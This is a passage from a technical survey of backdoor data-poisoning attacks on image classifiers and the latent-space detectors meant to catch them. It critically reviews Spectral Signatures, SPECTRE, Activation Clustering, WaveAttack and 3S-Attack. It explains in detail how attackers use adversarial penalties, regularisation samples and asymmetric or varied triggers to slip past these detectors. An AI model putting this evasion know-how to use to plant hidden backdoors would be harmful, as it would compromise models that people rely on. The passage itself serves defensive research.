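Hiding a trigger from view doesn't hide it inside the network. Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, poisoned CIFAR-10 with three triggers designed to be inconspicuous: WaNet's slight warping, a realistic reflection and a pattern of waves. In all three cases, the poisoned images formed a visibly separate cluster from the clean images of the target class. (An earlier version of the paper had the title *Circumventing Backdoor Defenses That Are Based on Latent Separability*.)

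Qi and colleagues offer two explanations, which they regard as complementary. The first is that networks tend to learn a far stronger signal for the trigger than the attack needs. A poisoned stop sign still has all the features that normally lead the network to classify it as a stop sign, so the trigger's signal has to be strong enough to outweigh them. Because only poisoned images contain this signal, the excess strength places their internal representations far from those of clean images.

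The other explanation is that the network learns a separate shortcut rule, "if the trigger is present, answer t", which ignores the rest of the image. Ordinary training does not reward the network for representing poisoned stop signs and genuine speed-limit signs similarly.

*Demon in the Variant* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) reports good evidence for the shortcut. Tang and colleagues put a trigger on 200 German road-sign images from a single class, about 0.5% of the training set, and relabelled them as the target class. The trained network then assigned 54.6% of triggered images from all classes to the target, although it had seen the trigger on only one class. For triggered random images that belonged to no class, the figure was 98.7%. So the network could recognise the trigger without relying on the sign. But the 54.6% suggests that content still had some influence, since a rule that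 ignored content would have worked on nearly every image.

Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, also found traces of the original content. In their handwritten-digit classifier, poisoned images lay close to clean images of the class they came from. They reason that if a network can still tell a 4 from a 7, it should represent a 4 with a trigger somewhat like other 4s. If so, a poisoned image can stand out because of its trigger, its original content, or both.

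### Four detectors that look for a second group

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, proposed a detector that relies on the strong signal. It has five steps:

1. Train a network on the suspect data and record the latent representation R(x) of every training image.
2. For each class, compute the average representation R̄ and subtract it from each image's representation.
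3. Stack the results as the rows of a matrix and find its top right singular vector v, which is the direction in which the class varies most.
4. Give each image the outlier score τᵢ = ((R(xᵢ) − R̄) · v)².
5. Remove the images with the highest scores, 1.5 times as many as the largest number of poisoned images expected, and train a new network on the rest.

The method works when the poisoned images determine v. If they make up a fraction ε of the class, and their mean is a distance Δ from the clean mean, the gap between the means adds ε(1 − ε)Δ² to the variance along the line between them. When Tran and colleagues added poisoned images of planes labelled as birds, the largest singular value of the bird class rose from 1,194 to 1,613, but the second largest rose only from 1,116 to 1,207.

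Tran and colleagues prove that if Δ² ≥ 6σ²/ε, where σ² is an upper limit on the variance of either group in any direction, then some threshold separates the groups by score, with less than a fraction ε of the clean images above it and less than a fraction ε of the poisoned images below it. The required gap is 7.7σ if 10% of the class is poisoned and 24.5σ if 1% is. The detector can succeed with a smaller gap, but the formula shows why rare poison is harder to find.

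In the main CIFAR-10 results, with 250 or 500 poisoned images added to a class of 5,000, the method removed every poisoned image in nine of sixteen runs. In the worst run, it missed 57 of 250, but the attack success rate still fell from 74.2% to 2.0% after retraining.

A small example shows how an attacker can make the score useless. Suppose the latent representation has two dimensions, and clean images have a variance of 4 along the first, perhaps because of lighting, and 1 along the second. Poisoned images make up a tenth of the class and have the same variances, but the trigger shifts them by Δ along the second dimension. The variance of the whole class is then 4 along the first dimension and 1 + 0.09Δ² along the second, so the second is the top direction only if Δ is more than about 5.8.

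| Gap Δ | Variance along the second dimension | Top direction | Average score, clean / poisoned | Average score after whitening, clean / poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10.00 | Second | 2 / 82 | 2 / 82 |
| 4 | 2.44 | First | 4 / 4 | 1.2 / 14.0 |
| 1 | 1.09 | First | 4 / 4 | 1.0 / 1.8 |

At a gap of 4, the groups barely overlap, even though the score measures lighting and has no connection with the trigger. If both groups are normally distributed, a cut halfway between their means along the second dimension puts about 98% of each group on the correct side. At a gap of 1, the same kind of cut puts only 69% of each group on the correct side, so the groups overlap substantially. Spectral Signatures fails equally in both cases, so its failure doesn't show that an attack has made the groups overlap.

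The last column of the table shows the effect of whitening, which rescales the space so that clean images vary equally in every direction. Whitening is the main idea of *SPECTRE* (Hayase, Kong and colleagues, 2021), a detector designed for this problem. It estimates the mean and covariance of the clean images with robust statistics, which a minority of outliers can't distort much, and uses these estimates to whiten the whole class. In the example, this halves the first dimension, and the second becomes the top direction again.

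The estimate must be robust because the covariance of the whole class includes the poison's contribution. Rescaling by that covariance would make the variance 1 in every direction, leaving the detector nothing to find. *Towards a Defense Against Federated Backdoor Attacks Under Continuous Training* (2022) makes the same point with a more general construction. SPECTRE's final score combines an image's overall distance from the centre with its distance along the top directions, because poison may spread over several of them. On CIFAR-10, with a single altered pixel as the trigger, Spectral Signatures failed with 64 to 256 poisoned images, while SPECTRE removed the backdoor at every number tested.

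Chen and colleagues' Activation Clustering reduces the representations of each class to about ten dimensions and splits them into two clusters with k-means, which assigns each point to the nearer of two centres. K-means returns two clusters even if the class is clean, so the defender must then decide whether one is poisoned. The most reliable method in their tests was to train a new network without one cluster and use it to classify the omitted images. If the network classifies most of the images labelled as speed-limit signs as stop signs, they are probably poisoned. Looking for an unusually small cluster takes less computation. On handwritten digits with 10% poison, clustering the representations sorted 99.97% of images correctly, compared with 58.6% for clustering the raw pixels.

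SCAn, from Tang and colleagues, treats a representation as the sum of a class identity and a variation, such as lighting or pose, whose distribution is the same in every class. It learns the variation from a small clean dataset. It then tests how much better two identities fit the images in each class than one does, and flags any class where the improvement is far larger than is typical across classes.

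Tang and colleagues built SCAn to catch their own attack, TaCT, whose trigger works only on images from a chosen source class. They limited the trigger to that class by also training the network on images from other classes that carried the trigger but kept their correct labels. On the German road signs, at a true positive rate of 95%, Activation Clustering had a false positive rate of 77.5% against TaCT, while SCAn's was 0.15%.

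Spectral Signatures is still a common test of stealth, despite its known weakness. *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack Against Quantum Neural Networks* (2026) reports an outlier score of 0.101 for its attack, compared with 0.122 for a clean reference and 0.205 for BadNets. A score this low is consistent with overlap between poisoned and clean samples, but we would also expect it if the two were clearly separated in a direction where clean images vary little.

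### Training the network to make the groups overlap

An attacker who controls training can ask for overlap directly. Tan and Shokri (2019), in *Bypassing Backdoor Detection Algorithms in Deep Learning*, added a second network, called a discriminator, that tries to tell poisoned from clean images by their latent representations. The classifier minimises

L(f(x), y) − λL_D(D(H(x)), B(x))

where L is the usual classification loss, H(x) is the latent representation, D is the discriminator's guess, B(x) records whether x carries the trigger, and L_D is the discriminator's error. The minus sign rewards the classifier for increasing that error, while the discriminator trains to reduce it. Ideally, they reach a point where the representations no longer contain anything that the discriminator can use.

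Tan and Shokri put a white square on 5% of the training images. On CIFAR-10 with a DenseNet network, Spectral Signatures missed 37 of the 2,241 poisoned images when the network was trained normally, and 1,406 when it was trained with the penalty. New networks trained on the remaining data had attack success rates of 1.1% in the first case and 97.3% in the second. With the penalty, the filter missed between 47% and 69% of the poisoned images across two kinds of network and two datasets.

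Activation Clustering did badly too. Tan and Shokri scored it with the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for a perfect split and about 0 for a random one. The score was at least 0.979 in every setting with ordinary training, but between 0.0006 and 0.642 with the penalty. A score of 0.642 is still a fairly good split, so the overlap was far from complete in at least one setting.

*Backdoor Attack with Imperceptible Input and Latent Modification* (Doan, Lao and Li, 2021) replaced the discriminator with a direct measure of the distance between the two groups. The method projects both groups onto several lines, sorts the values on each line, measures the distances between matching values and combines the results. It also trains the classifier together with the trigger, a barely visible change that differs from image to image. On CIFAR-10, the attack had an ASR of 99% and a benign accuracy of 94%.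 The Rand index was between 0.0002 and 0.101, lower than Tan and Shokri's in all four settings.

However, Doan and colleagues use only one line per class, taken from the weights of the final layer. For CIFAR-10, that means ten lines in a 512-dimensional space. They call the result a valid distance between the two distributions, but it would be zero if the distributions differed only by a shift at right angles to all ten lines. The penalty could therefore leave a gap that doesn't affect the final layer's output but that a detector could use. They tested overlap mainly with Activation Clustering, Spectral Signatures and t-SNE plots, none of which whitens the data as SPECTRE does.

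Both attacks require control of training because the penalty is part of the training objective. To compute it, the attacker needs the network's activations throughout training and must know which images carry the trigger.

This also limits who the attack can fool. When Tan and Shokri trained comparison networks on the same kind of poisoned data without the penalty, Spectral Signatures removed at least 97% of the poisoned samples. A victim who has the training data could therefore train a new network and use it, instead of the attacker's, to filter the data. The penalty is more useful in the supply-chain setting, against a defender who uses the attacker's network to examine suspicious queries.

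### Reducing the gap with data alone

Qi and colleagues asked whether an attacker who controls only a few training images could also suppress the separation. They first added regularisation samples, which carry the trigger but keep their correct labels. If the trigger outweighed all other features, the network would misclassify these images, so training weakens the trigger's signal. The samples also make the shortcut "trigger means t" wrong for at least half of the triggered images. Because the attacker chooses at random which triggered images to mislabel, the network has to combine the trigger with details of each image to fit them all.

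TaCT also uses correctly labelled triggered images, but takes them from a few chosen classes, so the network can fit them with a simple rule about which class the trigger works on. Qi and colleagues take theirs from all classes, so the network can't use such a rule.

Regularisation samples weaken the backdoor, so Qi and colleagues also use asymmetric triggers. The attacker puts a fainter or incomplete trigger in the training images and saves the full version for test time. The full trigger produces a stronger signal than the one the regularisation samples trained the network to resist. The defender sees only the weaker trigger, which should shift the representations of the poisoned training images less.

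They also vary the trigger from one training image to the next, so that the poisoned images shift in different directions. In the earlier example, suppose the poison instead consists of four equal groups, each shifted by 10 along its own dimension, and clean images have a variance of 1 along all four. The poison then adds at most 2.5 to the variance in any direction, down from 9. The total of 3.5 is below the variance of 4 due to lighting, so Spectral Signatures fails again, even though each poisoned image is as far from the clean average as before.

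Qi and colleagues built two attacks that follow this plan. Adap-Blend lays faint pieces of a picture over the image, and Adap-Patch adds one of several small, semi-transparent patches. In the main test, they trained a small ResNet-20 network on CIFAR-10 with 150 payload samples, 0.3% of the training set and about 3% of the target class. Adap-Blend also used 150 regularisation samples, and Adap-Patch used 300. The table gives the share of payload samples that each detector caught, averaged over three runs.

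| Attack | ASR without defence (%) | Spectral Signatures (%) | Activation Clustering (%) | SCAn (%) | SPECTRE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 99.9 | 98.0 | 100.0 | 99.1 | 100.0 |
| Blend | 89.0 | 53.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 96.4 |
| TaCT | 96.5 | 62.9 | 33.1 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Adap-Blend | 76.5 | 13.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 6.9 |
| Adap-Patch | 97.5 | 10.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Spectral Signatures had a false positive rate of 4.5% against both adaptive attacks, so it did only slightly better than removing images at random. SPECTRE's false positive rate was 0.5%, but nearly everything it removed was clean. After filtering with SPECTRE and retraining, the attack success rate was still 69.0% for Adap-Blend and 94.8% for Adap-Patch.

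The SPECTRE column is the most informative. Activation Clustering and SCAn caught none of the ordinary Blend images either, so their failure against Adap-Blend isn't evidence that the new design helped. SPECTRE caught 96.4% of Blend images and almost none of Adap-Blend's, although both attacks use the same picture. Qi and colleagues ran a similar comparison for patches, using Adap-Patch's triggers without regularisation samples, and SPECTRE caught 94.7% of those poisoned images.

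Further tests on Adap-Blend show how much each part contributes. With the weakened, varied trigger but no regularisation samples, SPECTRE caught 67.3% of the poisoned samples. With regularisation samples but the ordinary trigger, it caught 28.0%, and the ASR was only 52.1%. Adding more regularisation samples improved stealth but weakened the attack. With 200 of them, SPECTRE caught none of the poison and the ASR was 74.1%, but with 450 the ASR fell to 56.5%. These tests support the general account of why poison stands out, but they don't show which of the two explanations matters more, because regularisation samples weaken the signal and spoil the shortcut at the same time.

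The number of payload samples also matters, but reducing it isn't enough by itself. SPECTRE still caught 84.0% of Blend's poisoned images when there were only 50. Adap-Blend and Adap-Patch became much easier to detect as the payload grew towards 1,000 samples. Qi and colleagues conclude that the attacks need a moderate poisoning rate, because the network will learn a strong signal if the trigger appears often enough.

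The results outside the main test are less clear. On the German road signs, Spectral Signatures caught 74.4% of Adap-Patch's payload and 43.0% of Adap-Blend's, though with FPRs of 25.4% and 17.9%. Adap-Patch's ASR was only 63.1% there, even with a higher poisoning rate. SPECTRE caught nothing from either attack. It caught every BadNets image on that dataset but nothing from ordinary Blend or TaCT, so SPECTRE's failure to catch Adap-Blend there can't be credited to the attack's new design. *Backdoor Attacks Against Dataset Distillation* (2023) also found SPECTRE inconsistent across datasets, in tests on attacks that poison small synthetic training sets.

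On Imagenette, a ten-class selection of larger photographs, SPECTRE caught every Blend image and none of Adap-Blend's, as on CIFAR-10. But Adap-Blend's ASR was 60.8%, compared with 93.1% for Blend. Detection also depended on the network. With VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, Spectral Signatures caught 59.3% of Adap-Blend's payload and 53.3% of Adap-Patch's, while the other three detectors caught none. An attacker who can only poison the data doesn't choose the network, so they can't count on the ResNet-20 result.

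These results suggest that poisoned data alone can defeat these four detectors in some realistic conditions, with some loss of ASR. They don't cover defences that don't use clusters, such as pruning and fine-tuning.

### What a t-SNE plot can show

Qi et al. and Doan et al. both present t-SNE plots in which the poisoned points mix with the clean ones. t-SNE arranges points on a page so that close neighbours in the full space stay close. The distances it uses combine the differences in every dimension, so random variation in hundreds of dimensions can hide a consistent gap in one.

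For example, suppose a representation has 512 independent dimensions, each with a variance of 1, and the trigger shifts poisoned images by 4 along one of them. The squared distance between two clean images averages 1,024, with a standard deviation of 64. The average between a clean image and a poisoned one is 1,040, only a quarter of a standard deviation higher, so a t-SNE plot would probably show one mixed cloud. But a threshold midway between the two groups' means on the shifted dimension would sort about 98% of each group correctly.

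Hayase and colleagues found a real case of this with a simpler projection. They trained a network on CIFAR-10 with 250 poisoned images, each carrying one of two single-pixel triggers. The poisoned and clean points were indistinguishable in the plane of the two directions with the most variance, but separate in another plane with less variance.

The results for TaCT are another reason not to rely on plots. Tang and colleagues plotted its poisoned images along the two directions with the most variance and found them mixed with the clean ones, although SCAn could still tell them apart. Qi and colleagues later used t-SNE to plot the same attack on a network trained with standard data augmentation (random flips and crops), and the poisoned and clean images were notably separated.

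Qi and colleagues also tried a more direct test. They used the true labels to fit the flat boundary that best separates poisoned from clean points, then plotted each point's distance from it. The two groups were much closer than under ordinary attacks, but they still differed, and Qi and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't achieve complete overlap. However, they appear to have measured the same points they used to fit the boundary. This can exaggerate the difference, because a boundary in many dimensions can fit chance patterns. Testing the boundary on new poisoned images would show how much of the difference is real.

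Whether poisoned samples stand out also depends on which layer the defender examines. Doan and colleagues applied their penalty to the layer just before the output and tested that same layer, while Tran and colleagues got their best results slightly earlier in the network. A poisoned stop sign starts out as a picture of a stop sign, so if its final representation matches that of a speed-limit sign, the network must have brought the two together in earlier layers. A defender who examines those layers may find them still apart, so matching representations at the last layer don't establish that the poison is hidden throughout the network.

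## What do attacks that claim both kinds of stealth show?

FTrojan barely changes an image, but its poisoned samples form a separate cluster inside the network. Adap-Blend's samples mix with clean ones, but its trigger is visible. Xia and colleagues designed WaveAttack, presented at NeurIPS 2024, to avoid both weaknesses. 3S-Attack, from 2025, has a similar aim and needs only poisoned data.

The evidence that either WaveAttack or 3S-Attack achieves both kinds of stealth is weak. WaveAttack's trigger is a hundred times stronger in use than in training, and Xia and colleagues don't say which strength their image-quality figures describe. The 3S-Attack paper found that Activation Clustering, an older latent-space detector, catches the attack.

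### How WaveAttack builds its trigger

WaveAttack splits an image with the Haar wavelet and alters only HH, the component that holds the finest diagonal detail:

HH′ = HH + α · g(HH)

Here g is a small network that turns one image into another, and α sets the strength of the trigger. The inverse transform combines HH′ with the three unchanged components to produce the triggered image. Because g takes each image's own HH as input, every image gets a different trigger.

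The attacker trains g and the classifier together. Each batch mixes payload samples (triggered images with the target label), regularisation samples and clean images. The training objective is

L(payload, target label) + L(regularisation, true label) + L(clean, true label) + ‖g(HH)‖∞

where L is the usual classification loss. The last term is the largest value in g's output, so training favours a faint trigger.

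This objective has no term for the distance between poisoned and clean samples in latent space, which Tan and Shokri, and later Doan and colleagues, penalised directly. WaveAttack instead uses regularisation samples and an asymmetric trigger, as Qi and colleagues did in Adap-Blend, and sets α = 1 in training and α = 100 at test time. Any latent overlap is therefore a side effect, and only experiments can show whether it occurs.

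Xia and colleagues poison 10% of the training set, or 5,000 images on CIFAR-10, which makes latent overlap less likely. They don't say how many of these images are payload samples, but Adap-Blend was already much easier to detect as its number of payload samples neared 1,000.

### The reported results

On CIFAR-10, a clean model had a benign accuracy (BA) of 94.59%. The table compares WaveAttack with five older attacks. The last column gives the share of triggered images that Zeng and colleagues' 2021 spectral detector flagged.

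| Attack | BA (%) | ASR (%) | PSNR (dB) | Flagged by spectral detector (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 94.36 | 100 | 25.77 | 100 |
| Blend | 94.51 | 99.91 | 20.40 | 97.91 |
| WaNet | 94.23 | 99.57 | 30.91 | 0.12 |
| Adap-Blend | 94.31 | 71.57 | 25.97 | 1.25 |
| FTrojan | 94.29 | 100 | 44.07 | 78.11 |
| WaveAttack | 94.55 | 100 | 47.49 | 5.71 |

WaveAttack's ASR was also 100% on CIFAR-100, German road signs and a 20-class subset of ImageNet, and at least 99.76% with four other kinds of network on CIFAR-10. Replacing the Haar wavelet with a Daubechies wavelet lowered the ASR to 95.60% on CIFAR-10 and 80.43% on CIFAR-100.

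The spectral detector flagged far fewer WaveAttack images than FTrojan images. It flagged even fewer from WaNet and Adap-Blend, though neither was designed to hide in the spectrum. Xia and colleagues say that other kinds of detector catch those two more easily. They don't report a false positive rate or name the dataset. In the 2021 tests, the detector's false positive rate was about 2% or 12%, depending on the dataset, so a detection rate of 5.71% could be slightly better than guessing, or worse.

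### Two trigger strengths and one PSNR

Because g is fixed once training ends, raising α from 1 to 100 makes the change to any given image exactly 100 times larger, according to the formula. This multiplies the mean squared error by 10,000 and lowers the PSNR by 40 dB. A PSNR of 47.49 dB can therefore describe the training images or the test images, but not both. Xia and colleagues don't specify which in their paper or conference slides.

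The following arithmetic isn't in the paper. A PSNR of 47.49 dB corresponds to a mean squared error of 1.16, or a typical (root-mean-square) change of 1.08 grey levels per pixel on a 0–255 scale. If the change scales as the formula implies, and no pixel reaches 0 or 255, there are two possibilities.

| If 47.49 dB describes | Typical change in training | PSNR in training | Typical change at test time | PSNR at test time |
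|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training images (α = 1) | 1.08 levels | 47.5 dB | 108 levels | 7.5 dB |
| Test images (α = 100) | 0.011 levels | 87.5 dB | 1.08 levels | 47.5 dB |

In the first case, anyone could see the trigger when the attacker uses it. Some pixels would reach black or white before moving the full 108 levels. Even with this clipping, a trigger that pushes every pixel by 108 levels would give a PSNR of only about 9 dB if brightness is spread evenly over the scale, far below the 20.40 dB of Blend's cartoon overlay. WaveAttack also assumes that the attacker controls training, so the victim would see the conspicuous test images but never the training images, whose triggers are nearly invisible.

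In the second case, the trigger is as faint as claimed in the test images, but it hardly changes the training images. With a typical change of 0.011 levels, at most 0.05% of pixel values, or one or two of the 3,072 in a CIFAR-10 image, could move by the half level needed to survive rounding. Saving the images as 8-bit files would erase the trigger almost completely. An attacker who controls training can avoid this by keeping the images in memory as decimals. But it's hard to see how a classifier would learn such a weak signal, and the classification loss would push g towards a stronger one.

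The figures for Adap-Blend favour the first case. At full strength, its trigger is an overlay much like Blend's, yet Adap-Blend's PSNR is 5.6 dB higher, and the spectral detector flagged 1.25% of its images compared with 97.91% of Blend's. Both gaps make sense if Xia and colleagues measured Adap-Blend with its weaker training trigger. If so, they probably treated WaveAttack the same way.

The ASR on the ImageNet subset rose from 97.60% in the 2023 preprint to 100% in the published paper, while benign accuracy and PSNR stayed the same. This could mean that the published results use a stronger test trigger and that the PSNR describes the training images. However, benign accuracy on CIFAR-100 rose from 75.17% to 75.41%, which suggests a newly trained model, yet the PSNR there stayed at exactly 50.12 dB. The image-quality figures may simply have been carried over from the preprint.

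The first case seems more likely, but the code could limit the residual in a way that the formula doesn't show. Measuring ASR and PSNR on the same triggered images would show which case is right. It would also help to test strengths in between, such as α = 10, for which the paper reports no ASR. The PSNR at that strength would be about 27.5 dB if the first case is right.

### Do WaveAttack's samples overlap with clean ones?

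Xia and colleagues offer two pieces of evidence for overlap. One is a t-SNE plot for CIFAR-10 in which the poisoned points mix with clean points from the target class, while BadNets, Blend, WaNet and FTrojan each form two clusters. t-SNE plots are generally weak evidence of overlap, and it's unclear which images this one shows, because the text refers to test results but the caption refers to training samples. If the caption is right, the plot shows images with the weak triggers, and we can't tell from it where images with a trigger a hundred times stronger would appear.

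The other is a test of Spectral Signatures. For each of three datasets, the test used 9,000 benign samples and 1,000 poisoned ones, and measured how strongly each sample correlated with the top direction. Histograms of these correlations looked alike for the two groups.

But Spectral Signatures is meant to examine one class at a time, and 9,000 benign samples can't come from a single class unless images were reused. CIFAR-10 has 6,000 images per class, including the test set, and CIFAR-100 has 600. When a sample mixes several classes, the top direction probably reflects the differences between those classes, such as between animals and vehicles. The trigger might not show up in that direction even if the poisoned samples of the target class were far from the clean ones. The result is therefore weak evidence that Spectral Signatures fails against WaveAttack when used as intended, and even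 weaker evidence that the poisoned and clean samples overlap.

The paper has no results for Activation Clustering, SCAn or SPECTRE. SPECTRE is the most important omission because it had clearly distinguished ordinary Blend from Adap-Blend.

These tests also don't match the attacker that Xia and colleagues assume. Spectral Signatures filters training sets, which a customer who receives a finished model never sees. The customer could instead inspect queries, which would carry the strong trigger. Xia and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that they didn't consider an attacker who controls only the dataset. They say Qi and colleagues' work has the same limitation, but this is wrong because Adap-Blend and Adap-Patch need only poisoned data.

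### Tests on queries and finished models

The remaining tests fit the supply-chain setting better. STRIP blends a query with clean images and checks for low entropy, but WaveAttack's triggered images had higher entropy than clean ones.

A two-sided version of STRIP might do better. The defender could fit the same normal distribution to the entropies of clean images and flag queries in either tail, which requires no examples of the trigger. Allowing a 0.5% false positive rate in each tail would keep the total at 1%. The number of triggered images caught would depend on how far their entropies lie from those of clean images, which Xia and colleagues show only in histograms. An attacker who expected the test could also try to bring the entropy of triggered images back to normal.

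The high entropy needs explaining. If blending halves a trigger with α = 100, the trigger is still fifty times stronger than in training, so we might expect it to keep forcing the target class. The STRIP test may have used the weak trigger, which the regularisation samples had taught the model to treat as ambiguous. Alternatively, because g fits each trigger to its image, the trigger may stop working once other images are blended in.

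Neural Cleanse gave every WaveAttack model an anomaly index below its threshold, and Grad-CAM produced similar heat maps for clean and backdoored models. These results aren't surprising, because WaveAttack's trigger, like FTrojan's, covers the whole image. It also differs from one image to the next.

Xia and colleagues also tested pruning on CIFAR-10. As they removed more neurons, WaveAttack kept a higher ASR than the other attacks, although it ended up close to Adap-Blend. But they describe only the pruning step of Fine-Pruning, not the retraining. They report similar success against a defence they call ANP. That abbreviation usually stands for Adversarial Neuron Pruning (Wu and Wang, 2021), but they cite a different paper, by Huang and Bu, about pruning feature maps, so it's unclear which defence WaveAttack resisted in that test.

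A Gaussian filter weakened WaveAttack much more than a Wiener filter did. On CIFAR-10, the Gaussian filter cut WaveAttack's ASR to 16.72%, with benign accuracy at 72.94%, while the Wiener filter left the ASR at 77.08%, with benign accuracy at 69.58%. The same filters cut FTrojan's ASR to 10.07% and 12.13%, respectively. On CIFAR-100, WaveAttack's ASR was 7.92% after the Gaussian filter and 76.00% after the Wiener filter.

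The Gaussian result is what we'd expect for a trigger confined to the finest detail. Xia and colleagues attribute WaveAttack's advantage under the Wiener filter to FTrojan swapping the values of two random pixels after the cosine transform, but FTrojan adds a fixed amount to two chosen frequencies. WaveAttack may instead do better because a Wiener filter smooths an image less where the image varies most. WaveAttack's generator works from the image's own fine detail, so it may put much of its trigger in those places. WaveAttack's very strong test trigger could also survive filtering better than FTrojan's faint one.

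### What other researchers found

Two later papers by other groups include tests of WaveAttack. Both groups were promoting their own work and had an interest in showing that existing defences or attacks fall short, so their choice of settings deserves some caution.

Wang, Li and Wong (2026), in *DSA*, present a rival attack that places triggered images in regions where clean data are scarce, and argue that fine-tuning on clean data has little effect there. For comparison, they ran WaveAttack with its official code and default settings at three poisoning rates. They then applied Feature Shift Tuning (FST), an erasure defence that retrains the model on a small clean set.

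Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *BDFirewall*, present a defence for customers who can't see inside the model. It cleans each query in three stages. The first finds and repaints pasted patches, the second separates out patterns laid over the whole image, and the third adds light noise to break faint triggers before a diffusion model restores the picture. They compared it with two existing cleaning methods, ZIP and SampDetox, which also use diffusion models. (Wei and Chen, two of WaveAttack's authors, also worked on SampDetox.)

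The table shows the results on CIFAR-10, before and after each defence.

| Defence | Poisoning rate | BA (%) | ASR (%) | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FST | 5% | 89.1 → 74.1 | 100 → 13.8 | Wang and colleagues, *DSA* |
| FST | 1% | 91.5 → 80.1 | 99.8 → 8.6 | Wang and colleagues, *DSA* |
| FST | 0.5% | 88.7 → 76.6 | 100 → 5.2 | Wang and colleagues, *DSA* |
| ZIP | – | 92.33 → 78.94 | 90.84 → 3.12 | Li and colleagues, *BDFirewall* |
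| SampDetox | – | 92.33 → 82.99 | 90.84 → 2.69 | Li and colleagues, *BDFirewall* |
| BDFirewall | – | 92.33 → 84.57 | 90.84 → 2.76 | Li and colleagues, *BDFirewall* |

All four defences nearly eliminated the backdoor but reduced benign accuracy by 8 to 15 points. For FST, this loss was specific to WaveAttack. In the DSA experiments, FST lowered the accuracy of a BadNets model with 5% poison by only two points, from 92.1% to 90.1%. WaveAttack also kept a higher ASR after FST than any other older attack at each poisoning rate on CIFAR-10. On MNIST, road signs and TinyImageNet, FST left WaveAttack's ASR at 0.6% or less.

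The DSA results warrant caution because WaveAttack's accuracy and ASR before any defence are identical on CIFAR-10 and on road signs at two of the three poisoning rates (91.5% accuracy and 99.8% ASR at one, 88.7% and 100% at the other). This looks like a copying error, though the figures after FST differ between the datasets.

If the CIFAR-10 figures are right, they partly fill the gap that Xia and colleagues left. Wang and colleagues assume an attacker who can alter only the training data, and they trained the victim's model in the same way for every attack in their main comparison. WaveAttack still had an ASR of 100% with 0.5% of the data poisoned. However, its benign accuracy at that rate was 88.7%, compared with 91.3% for BadNets, whereas Xia and colleagues had found almost no loss of accuracy.

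Reconstructive Neuron Pruning also neutralised every attack except DSA in the same tests. It finds suspicious neurons by making the model unlearn and then recover its normal task. SampDetox reduced WaveAttack's ASR to 7.61%, with a benign accuracy of 91.61%. That accuracy is much higher than in the BDFirewall tests, possibly because the DSA team describe SampDetox as cleaning data before training, whereas the BDFirewall team used it on queries.

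Li and colleagues seem to have used a faint trigger when they tested BDFirewall against WaveAttack, although they don't state the value of α. They place WaveAttack among the triggers that people can barely see, and after cleaning, the model assigned 80.69% of triggered images to their correct class. If so, a faint version of WaveAttack can work, but with an ASR of 90.84% and little resistance to cleaning.

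None of these results tests whether WaveAttack's samples overlap with clean ones in latent space. The evidence for that claim is still the t-SNE plot and the flawed test of Spectral Signatures.

### 3S-Attack and what its designers found

*3S-Attack* (Yin, Arnaboldi and colleagues, 2025) aims to make poisoned images look normal to people (spatial stealth), have a normal frequency spectrum (spectral stealth) and produce normal activations inside the model (semantic stealth). The attacker can poison the training data but has no access to the victim's network or training process.

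The main difficulty is that the victim's latent space doesn't exist until the victim trains the model. Yin and colleagues try to predict it by training their own model on clean data. They take an image of the target class, use Grad-CAM to find the parts their model relies on, and darken the rest. They then compare the cosine coefficients of the two versions and keep the frequencies where the coefficients hardly changed, on the theory that these frequencies carry the features that matter for classification. To poison another image, they pull its coefficients at those frequencies towards the values in the target-class image, then limit how much any pixel can change.

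The trigger is meant to activate the same neurons in the victim's model as genuine images of the target class. But a frequency can stay unchanged without being important. The paper's algorithm selects a frequency if the absolute difference between the two versions is small, so one that is almost empty in both would pass easily. Most high frequencies in a photograph are almost empty. Elsewhere the paper describes the comparison as a percentage, which would reduce this problem.

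3S-Attack was reasonably effective, with an ASR that ranged from 89.29% on CIFAR-10 to 97.42% on Animal-10, a set of larger animal photographs. PSNR was 35.65 dB on CIFAR-10 and 30.83 dB on Animal-10, or typical changes of about 4 and 7 grey levels. These changes are larger than the one implied by WaveAttack's headline figure, but 3S-Attack uses the same trigger strength in training and at test time, so it is clear which images the PSNR describes. The main results don't include benign accuracy, so they don't show how much a victim might notice.

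Yin and colleagues tested six defences, on road signs and Animal-10 only.

| Defence | German road signs | Animal-10 |
|---|---|---|
| STRIP | Evaded | Evaded |
| Grad-CAM | Evaded | Evaded |
| Fine-Pruning | Evaded | Evaded |
| Spectral detector | Flagged 1.46% of triggered images | Flagged 0.98% of triggered images |
| Neural Cleanse | Detected | Evaded (index 1.73, threshold 2) |
| Activation Clustering | Detected | Detected |

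The spectral result is the strongest. On road signs, the detector flagged 1.46% of clean images, the same rate as for 3S-Attack's images, so it did no better than guessing. The same detector flagged at least 98% of images from BadNets, FIBA and two other attacks on both datasets. Yin and colleagues explain that their trigger usually changes only 1% to 5% of the frequencies, without a regular pattern, and that the detector had learned from triggers with more regular patterns. A detector trained on 3S-Attack's images might do much better, as happened with the smooth trigger of 2021.

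Activation Clustering results contradict the claim of semantic stealth. In both datasets, the target class split into two clusters more cleanly than the clean classes did. The paper accepts that the attack "does not yet achieve complete semantic stealth", and suggests that the victim's model may still assign some neurons to the trigger, which the attacker can't prevent without access to training. This is a serious weakness because Activation Clustering isn't especially sensitive. It missed even ordinary Blend in Qi and colleagues' main test.

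Yin and colleagues call 3S-Attack the first attack to achieve semantic stealth through poisoned data alone. Adap-Blend and Adap-Patch were designed for the same goal three years earlier and had better results against Activation Clustering, though their triggers were more visible. Yin and colleagues do not compare 3S-Attack with either of these attacks or with WaveAttack, and they report no results for SPECTRE, blurring, compression or Fine-Pruning's retraining step. There appear to be no independent tests of 3S-Attack, so the evidence for its success against the other defences comes from its designers' experiments with two datasets.

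## Do newer detectors catch attacks built to overlap in latent space?

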